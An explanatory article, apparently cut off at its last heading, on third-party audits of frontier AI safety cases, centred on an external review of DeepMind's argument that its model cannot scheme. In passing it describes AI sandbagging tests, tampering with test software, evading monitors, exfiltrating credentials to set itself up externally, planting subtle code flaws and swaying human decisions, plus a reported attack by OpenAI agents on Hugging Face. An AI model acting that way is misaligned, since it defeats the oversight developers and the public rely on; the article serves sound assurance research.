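# Third-party audits of AI safety cases and who may close their findings

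## What a safety case is and what happens to an audit finding

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, several companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have adopted the practice, and some let outside organisations audit their cases. The auditor looks for weaknesses in the case and records each one as a finding. The developer replies in writing and often fixes something. The finding is closed when somebody decides that it needs no further action.

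It is not obvious who should decide whether to close a finding, because the people who understand a repair best usually work for the company that wants to use or release the model, and the auditor who raised the finding may have lost access by the time the repair is ready.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of one system in one application and one operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. Because a safety case is limited to one application and environment, a case for a chatbot that runs behind a content filter does not carry over to the same model with the filter off.

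At the head of a case stands the top claim, the statement that the whole document exists to support. Sub-claims divide it into pieces small enough to check. Evidence is the data: test results, logs, design records. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims, and a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, on the company's internal code. A much shortened case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

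- Top claim: the agent is unlikely to cause serious damage when company engineers use it on internal code.
  - Argument: serious damage would require either an escape from the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the agent runs) or a harmful action inside it.
  - Sub-claim 1: the agent cannot escape from the sandbox.
    - Evidence: a security team tried for two weeks to break out and failed.
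  - Sub-claim 2: a monitor stops harmful actions inside the sandbox.
    - Argument: a second model reads every action before it runs and holds suspicious ones for a person to check, and the actions in the test resemble what the agent could do in real use.
    - Evidence: the monitor caught 96 of 100 harmful actions that testers planted.
    - Defeater: every planted action was a single command, whereas the agent could spread the damage over many harmless-looking steps.

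The figure of 96 supports sub-claim 2 only if the test resembles real use, and the defeater is a reason to doubt that it does. It doesn't cast doubt on the figure itself, and the sub-claim may still be true. Other defeaters cast doubt on a claim directly (somebody shows the agent leaving the sandbox) or on the evidence (the testers miscounted). Another defeater is that harmful actions may be repeated. If each one has a 0.04 probability of slipping past the monitor, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of fifty gets through is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 per cent.

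Engineers often draw such a tree as a diagram. According to evidence from 2014, the safety cases for three-quarters of British military aircraft used one such format, Goal Structuring Notation. Its evidence boxes may hold only references to data or results, so the author has to put the reasoning elsewhere in the diagram, where a reader can challenge it.

### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. Regulations have required offshore oil and gas operators to produce them since 1992, and the practice has spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning components. Safety cases suit a regulator who sets goals and leaves the operator to show how it will meet them. The operator starts the case when development starts and keeps revising it until the system goes out of service.

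Two 2024 papers brought the idea to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues set out a framework for arguing that a model is unlikely to cause large-scale harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, said that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Both papers appealed to the record of safety cases in older industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set a research agenda on safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since published sketches of safety cases, including an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) adopted them as an "aspirational north star" for training runs.

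Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think the AI field has gone wrong in borrowing safety cases from hazardous industries. The 2024 papers recommend safety cases because they have worked in those industries. Feakins and colleagues' main argument is that this success came from a body of methods, so a developer who uses the term "safety case" without those methods cannot cite that record as support.

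The method that Feakins and colleagues find most lacking in the AI literature is attention to the whole life of a system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights only add to that. In much of the AI literature, by contrast, developers test a finished model for dangerous behaviour and, if they find none, infer that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues also point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", an established term for safety cases that exist to rubber-stamp a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to the use of safety cases altogether on related grounds. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that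 developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

The charge about timing fits some of its targets better than others. Clymer and colleagues considered only deployment decisions, though they thought their framework could extend to training. Buhl and colleagues asked developers to justify both deployment and development, in which they included training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines concern training itself, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

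The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engineer can calculate why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can do the same for the behaviour of a large neural network. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with frontier models. OpenAI says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to match for a similar reason, since complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An AI safety case will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished model than an aviation case does. The complaints about missing arguments and paper safety still apply, and they concern defects that an auditor can look for.

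### Three jobs that share a name

The word "audit" covers kinds of work that have little in common. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen observes that people use the terms red teaming, auditing, evaluation and impact assessment sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for "a dramatically different set of activities". She worries that a company could pass something that sounds meaningful without making anyone safer.

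Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts by running experiments on a system from those who analyse evidence by working out what the available facts imply about risk. The two tasks require different skills, and he is not convinced that any one organisation should do both.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK AI Security Institute both test models for dangerous capabilities, and security specialists try to break into developers' systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, values outside testing partly because an outsider with different techniques may find a danger that the developer's own tests would never reveal. Test results provide facts about a model, but they do not settle on their own whether it is safe enough to use, and someone still has to make that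 argument.

A reviewer of the developer's own case follows the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences, unstated assumptions and selective use of data. METR did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and outside researchers did it with Google DeepMind's case that its models were incapable of scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers do not share. Such a review can expose errors that no test would catch, but it depends on what the developer supplies. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents represent the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. Shlegeris expects companies themselves to report most of the relevant facts during the period of greatest risk, so a reviewer will usually have only indirect access to the raw evidence.

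In an independent risk assessment, the assessor gathers evidence, decides what it implies and publishes its own conclusion, rather than starting from the developer's document. Shlegeris counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as one, since it both generates facts and analyses them. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming, began one at OpenAI in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests fail to elicit subversion, that models have refrained from it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These could be the sub-claims of a safety case, except that Apollo, rather than OpenAI, will write the conclusion.

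OpenAI signed up three other evaluators at the same time, and their tasks differ. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is a reviewer's task. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Frontier Model Forum calls such help supplementation, meaning extra expertise for the developer's team, and it is hard to call it an audit. The label on a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much assurance the work can give. It is more useful to check, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) proposes, whether the developer controls which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the result becomes public.

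Each job produces a different kind of finding. A tester who gets past a monitor has found a fault in a safeguard that the developer can repair. A reviewer who shows that a test does not support a claim has found a gap in reasoning, which the developer might fix with new evidence, a weaker claim or another safeguard. When an independent assessor concludes that the risk is higher than the developer believes, the finding may be just a disagreement about the level of risk, with nothing to repair or close.

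### The life of a finding

In the coding agent example, the auditor notices that every planted action was a single command. This defeater becomes a finding when the auditor writes it down, names the inference it undermines and sends it to the developer.

The finding then needs a severity grade, which usually depends on how far it damages the conclusion. If sub-claim 2 fails, the top claim fails too, because nothing else in this safety case protects against harmful actions inside the sandbox. The grade should therefore be high. A misprint in a table of results should get a low grade.

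The developer answers with a written resolution stating what it has fixed, what it disputes and what risk it proposes to accept. It might build new tests in which damage accumulates over many steps, find that the monitor catches only 70 attacks in 100, retrain it and report that it now catches 93. Or it might dispute the finding, arguing that the agent's sessions are too short for a slow attack. Neither answer is enough by itself. In the next stage, verification, someone outside the team under review checks that the repair exists and works, here by running slow attacks that the monitor's makers have never seen. Auditors do not always reach this stage. In October 2026 CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators who found the flaws had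 not verified the patches.

If the developer's repair works, the finding can close. If the developer persuades the auditor that there was no defect, the auditor withdraws the finding. If the finding is true and the developer goes ahead without a full repair, the right entry is risk acceptance, with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

Older industries have tools for this last situation. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of the hazards an organisation must deal with, and may link it to a system that assigns the work. Some risk remains after every reasonable measure, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which permits the owner to stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues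 think that this principle also eases a difficulty peculiar to advanced AI. Ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of human extinction seems infinite, which would rule out any activity with even a negligible probability of causing it. The principle gives the decision to a person who has to answer for it, though it does not make the probability any easier to estimate.

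Repair and acceptance are easy to confuse because many repairs are partial. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that they present as cutting the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer could be tempted to record this large improvement as "fixed". Recording it as "reduced, remainder accepted" would show whoever later has to decide about a more capable model that a fraction of a per cent of the risk remained.

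A developer can cite these entries as evidence in its safety case, for example by stating that outside auditors raised 20 findings and all 20 are closed. That statement could be true even if the auditor verified repairs for only 11 findings and withdrew 2, while the developer accepted 4 as risks and declared the other 3 repaired without any outside check. The count also gives a misprint the same weight as a monitor that misses slow attacks. If the team under review decides which findings are closed, its own judgement looks like outside evidence when it appears in the safety case. A mistaken closure also removes the warning that sub-claim 2 is in doubt, and suggests to the next reader that outside experts examined the monitor and passed it.

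## How an outside auditor tests a safety case

In April 2026 a team of outside researchers published a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the work, so readers can see where the findings came from. The reviewers checked whether the conclusion followed from the published argument, the published test results and some of the company's other public documents. They ran no experiments on the model.

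### The argument under review

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. Its first premise is that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, cannot cause severe harm without both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness is the model's ability to know facts about itself and its deployment, use them to get things done and seek out more. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. It follows that the model cannot cause severe harm, whatever its aims.

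The first premise is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the second is that the model lacks at least one of them. The conclusion is that the model cannot cause severe harm. The inference is valid, so anyone who disputes the conclusion must dispute a premise. Engineers call this an inability argument. It doesn't require the developer to show that the model's aims are good, which is harder.

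For the first premise, Google DeepMind cited expert opinion on situational awareness and, for stealth, compared the model to human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, the company ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to spot a chance to subvert its task, remove the traces and avoid later detection. In most of the awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. Google DeepMind reported that the model did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

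The reviewers approved of much of this, finding the argument clearer than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They also commended the company for publishing its tests and listing some defeaters (reasons its own argument might fail).

### Assurance 2.0 and residual doubt

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) presented it in *Assurance 2.0* as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Bloomfield also helped design the review of Google DeepMind's case, so the reviewers' favourable opinion of the method is not independent.

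Assurance 2.0 requires each step of reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In the coding agent example, the sub-claims about the sandbox and the monitor guarantee the top claim only if there is no third route to serious damage. Under Assurance 2.0, the author has to state that condition as a separate claim, called a side-claim, and support it with evidence. An auditor can then challenge the side-claim.

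The method also requires a deliberate search for defeaters and a record of each one and its answer. The search ends when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubt always remains, however. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two simultaneous faults and have good evidence that two is enough, but a third fault is still possible. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls this a residual doubt. The developer may accept the risk if it is small enough, as long as the decision is deliberate and recorded in the safety case. If the risk is too large, the doubt is an ordinary defeater and needs a repair. Small risks also need to be tracked together, because their total may be more than the developer could accept.

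Bloomfield and Rushby show that the probability of the top claim being false is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the sub-claims leave a case uncovered, that the evidence misleads, and that the reasoning is faulty somewhere. If these are 1, 2 and 1 per cent, the top claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being false. But they do not let a developer add every doubt to this sum. If somebody suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, the developer has to investigate and remove the doubt, because correcting one step may change the steps around it.

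*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an older way to measure confidence, a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters raised and x is the number resolved. Like a count of closed findings, the score doesn't reflect how much each defeater matters.

### Fixing what the case is about

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. The team then tried to establish what decision the case was meant to support, because a research paper can leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a justification for deploying a model.

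The reviewers could not determine whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision. The model card, a short public document about Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the safety case and reports that an experimental version of the model stayed below the company's alert threshold for dangerous capabilities. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, in a version published later, describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists deceptive alignment among the dangers the company tests for and describes an internal council that informs release decisions, but it does not specify whether the council relied on the safety case. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant the case only as research, many of the reviewers' findings are requests for further work rather than objections to something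 the company did.

The top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument supporting it. Most of the supporting text concerns harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the softer phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers asked Google DeepMind about the claim and understood that the broad wording was intentional. The company assumed that ordinary oversight would stop any other kind of harm. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

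Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written in a separate paper that society, not the company, should decide the threshold. The reviewers answered that, until society does so, the developer has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. To proceed with the review, they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They took it from a New York law on frontier AI and a British government scale for security risks.

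It was also unclear which system the case covered. "AI model X" could mean the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers drew a diagram with eleven components in four layers: the people who set tasks and can intervene; the software that assembles prompts, stores memory and chains actions; the language model; and the controls and tools through which it acts. Google DeepMind mainly tested the language model. The other components matter because a model that shows little awareness of its situation in a single session may learn a good deal about it from stored notes, retrieved documents and tool output.

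"Internal deployment" was also ambiguous, since it could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services with billions of users. Google DeepMind extended the safety case only to the model's immediate successors within four months, although its engineers would spend those months improving abilities that also make a model stealthier, such as planning and understanding what other people believe.

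### Routes to harm

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out for themselves how an internally deployed model might cause severe harm. If they had started from the developer's list of dangers, they might have missed any that the developer had overlooked.

Some routes to harm begin long before any damage occurs. For example, a misaligned model might help write a tool that searches code for security flaws, and add a pattern that makes the tool skip certain files. The change is tiny and passes review. Months later, a more capable model could exploit a flaw in one of those files. In a related route, the first model behaves well, but engineers hand it more and more of their work until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

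Other routes lead directly to harm. In one scenario, a safety researcher testing an agent in a sandbox mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords and other credentials, sends them outside the company and sets itself up on an external machine. The reviewers list cybersecurity skill and long-range planning as necessary for this scenario, but stealth and situational awareness as only helpful. If they are right, a model could cause harm this way even if Google DeepMind's tests had correctly found that it lacked stealth and situational awareness.

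The team rated this scenario and two similar ones as moderately plausible without further defences, based on its own judgement. The scenarios are still useful without an exact probability, because the first premise is that severe harm *needs* both abilities, and a single credible exception is enough to refute it.

### Checking the inferences

Two team members then went through the argument claim by claim. Each took one branch, looked for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. Their list has 20 entries, of which ten are marked as defeaters that Google DeepMind had already noted. It had noted, for example, that a model may act faster than people can follow, that its code may be too sophisticated for its overseers to understand, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy.

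Google DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the defeaters, half the list. The reviewers objected that it still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why those risks were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer can't turn a defeater into a residual doubt merely by mentioning it.

Two of the new defeaters concern the word "both" in the first premise. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if somebody supplied the missing information in its instructions, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks stealth and also lacks situational awareness. The original case required showing only one of these.

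The safety case would be much harder to support if the developer had to show that the model lacks both stealth and awareness, rather than at least one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer is 90 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the developer can be 99 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one ability, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but only 81 per cent sure that it lacks both. Independence is doubtful, because if the model deliberately did badly on the tests, both results would mislead in the same direction, and 99 per cent would be too high.

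The reviewers also read the literature behind the claims. Google DeepMind had cited work by Ajeya Cotra and by Richard Ngo and colleagues as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. Cotra's report supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but it sets no minimum level. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in its reward, but the safety case omits this discussion.

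The reviewers found a more serious gap in the evidence for the claim that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's diagram labels this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper with the analogy to employees. They gave two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change with privileged access, without anyone having to hide anything.

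The counter-examples are good but not as strong as the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as their threshold for severe harm. The reviewers put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but this is an estimate, and the headline of the article they cite gives it as "up to £2.3bn". Both events were also accidents. They show that one approved change can do enormous damage, which refutes the claim as Google DeepMind worded it. But someone doing the damage deliberately would still have to make the change look innocent, and that takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than the top human level that the safety case requires.

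### Weighing the evidence

The second premise rests on test results, and here the reviewers asked how much a failed test reveals about a model's abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing two probabilities: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

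A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio near 1 provides little evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio in their codebreaking during the Second World War.

A safety case might claim that a model lacks stealth, citing as evidence that it failed a test in which it had to cover its tracks. If a model without stealth fails this test 90 per cent of the time, and a stealthy model fails it 30 per cent of the time because it sometimes mishandles the tools, the ratio of the two failure rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. An auditor who began with even odds should now think there is a 75 per cent probability that the model lacks stealth. But a stealthy model might also fail on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. If that raises its failure rate to 75 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the auditor's probability to about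 55 per cent. The value of the same test result therefore depends almost entirely on how the auditor thinks a dangerous model would behave.

Counting similar tests as separate evidence is another easy mistake. Eleven independent tests with a ratio of 3 each would give combined odds of 3^11, or about 177,000 to 1. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, and put the number of distinct tests at about three, which gives odds of only 27 to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise looking for further evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to somebody who already knew the first result. Another test of the same kind rarely provides such evidence.

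Evidence can also support a different claim from the one that matters. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate the measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from the useful claim, which states what it means. Their longer report illustrates the gap with American aircraft that returned from missions in the Second World War. The fuselages had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11. Planes hit badly in the engine had not come back, so they were missing from the sample. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the engines, even though the fuselages had more holes.

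The measured claims in Google DeepMind's safety case are about the tests, but the useful ones are about the model in deployment. The reviewers graded the support for six of these claims on a five-level scale: strong, moderate, weak, mixed or neutral, and disconfirming.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
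| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The second premise needs the model to lack stealth and situational awareness, but the evidence that it lacks either is weak at best. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence on stealth. One tested whether the model could cover its tracks, and the other whether it could slip forbidden content past a monitoring system. Failure on a third, a long strategic task, could equally be a sign of poor planning. The awareness tests had a similar weakness, since a model might understand its situation but fail them because it lacked persistence or skill with tools.

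The reviewers published these grades without likelihood ratios because they considered the underlying probabilities highly subjective and the tests too closely related to combine. Also, the main disagreement was about whether the tests measure the right thing and carry over to real use, which could not be settled by calculation. The two members who did the weighing found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise against making any numerical score a rigid test, although they recommend trying a range of numbers to see which assumptions matter.

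Without numbers, it is hard to say how far apart "moderate" and "weak" are, and another team might grade the same evidence differently. But exact figures would probably have given a false impression of precision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper also led by Steve Barrett, shows how demanding they can be. It applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. Being 95 per cent confident in the whole required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could be so confident in claims about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has far more than seven parts. Several independent arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

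### Counter-cases

Finally, the team built counter-cases. In Bloomfield and Rushby's original proposal, a counter-case is a safety case for the opposite conclusion, perhaps written by a separate team. It needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The reviewers' three counter-cases are more modest. They try to show that Google DeepMind has not yet justified its claim that the model can't cause severe harm, not that the model will cause it.

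The first challenges the reliance on tests. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging, but according to the reviewers it took no measures against this and did not work out how much it would weaken the conclusion. The results are therefore lower bounds on the model's abilities. The reasoning is also circular, because a model with some strategic awareness would have the means and a motive to fail a test of it. The reviewers' summary lists the absence of a *proof* that the model had not sandbagged, which is a lot to ask, because a model that cannot do a task and one that pretends it cannot may behave identically in the test. Their appendix makes the more practical requests that Google DeepMind could have used techniques that draw out hidden abilities, or examined the model's internal workings.

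In the same counter-case, the reviewers also make a much more general objection. Systems that can cause severe harm, they write, typically need a demonstrated probability of failure of around one in a billion, and no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. Even under ideal conditions, establishing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. This objection would defeat any safety case that rests on behavioural tests, however good the tests, so it gives a developer little help in deciding which test to improve. It is better read as an argument for other kinds of evidence and other safeguards.

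In the second counter-case, the reviewers doubt that people can oversee a model as they oversee colleagues. A model may produce more work than anyone can check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Tired or hurried supervisors also tend to trust automated output. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who may shut the model down, so an auditor has little basis for judging whether the oversight would work.

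The third counter-case concerns the testing and oversight around the product. Frontier models change often, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. The test software might contain errors, or the model might tamper with it. Commercial pressure might weaken oversight after approval, and people without the right training might misjudge the results. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require checks on the organisation as well as the product. This counter-case applies to the whole industry, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

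### What the review cost and where it left the findings

Six people spent about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, on one round of criticism of a safety case. Their backgrounds ranged from safety engineering to machine learning, and some had never worked on a safety case before. A developer under pressure to release a model might not want to wait three months, and several rounds could take much longer.

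The reviewers probably spent some of their time on work that a closer relationship with the developer would have made unnecessary. When they compared their final results with the doubts they had written down after the first reading, they found that they had spotted many of the main problems from the start, at least when they pooled everyone's notes. They say that with regular contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description and risk analysis, both of which they had to construct themselves. But they think auditors should do some of this work anyway, before they see the developer's version, because it deepens their understanding and protects them from adopting the developer's assumptions.

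Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public material. It could not rerun the tests, read the model's transcripts or check whether the company had an unpublished hazard analysis, so some apparent gaps in the safety case may be gaps only in what the company published.

The review also came too late to influence any decision the safety case may have supported. It appeared eleven months after the case, which extended only to successors within four months.

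Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Its paper *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* is about whether models *tend* to scheme when given an opportunity. The reviewers had noted at the outset that the safety case dealt only with whether the model could scheme, but they ran out of time to develop the point. Such work might eventually supply part of the missing evidence, but it does not answer the 20 defeaters. No public record shows that Google DeepMind has repaired, disputed or formally accepted any of them since the review.

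## What auditors may see and what they may publish

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had no hazard analysis or had kept one private. An auditor with access to internal documents could have found out. But the developer decides how much access to give, and its contract with the auditor usually also determines how much of the result the public may read. The terms for both access and publication changed quickly during 2026.

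### How access limits a conclusion

An auditor with only public documents can check whether the published evidence supports the published claim, but must trust the evidence itself. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026, show what further access adds. For the first, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents included the unredacted risk report and a draft review of it by an internal Anthropic team.

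METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic had gone back to them. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

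METR also saw the questionnaire. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the probability at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent.

A reader of the public report could not have found the miscount. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could say only that it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five to change their answers. Based on its own tests and the model's months in public use, METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

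An auditor with access to a model can produce evidence as well as read it. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the final version, a variant METR calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. It matters a good deal which version an auditor tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

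Tests of a finished model also come late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company running the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. To examine these risks, an auditor needs to see code, training records and monitoring logs, and to talk to staff.

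Auditors need time to use what they receive. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

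### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale that tells readers how far they can rely on an audit. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now audit frontier developers. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system.
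- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can draw conclusions about risks across the company as well as in one system.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. The conclusions cover the whole company, but the auditor still can't exclude serious deception.
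- **AAL-4** requires enough access and checking for the auditor to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and call for research and early pilots.

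An audit's AAL describes the audit, not the system, so an AAL-2 audit may well find a model more dangerous than an AAL-1 audit of it did. Below AAL-4, any favourable conclusion also depends on the assumption that the company has not misled the auditor about something important. In Assurance 2.0 this assumption is a side-claim, and the auditor ought to state it.

For the coding agent, an auditor at AAL-1 might confirm from the company's test log that the monitor caught 96 of 100 planted actions. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the monitor's code and ask engineers whether it runs on every machine the agent can use. The auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out the possibility that the company had run the test five times and supplied the best log.

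A change to the model or its surrounding software can also make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

### Redaction, veto and attestation

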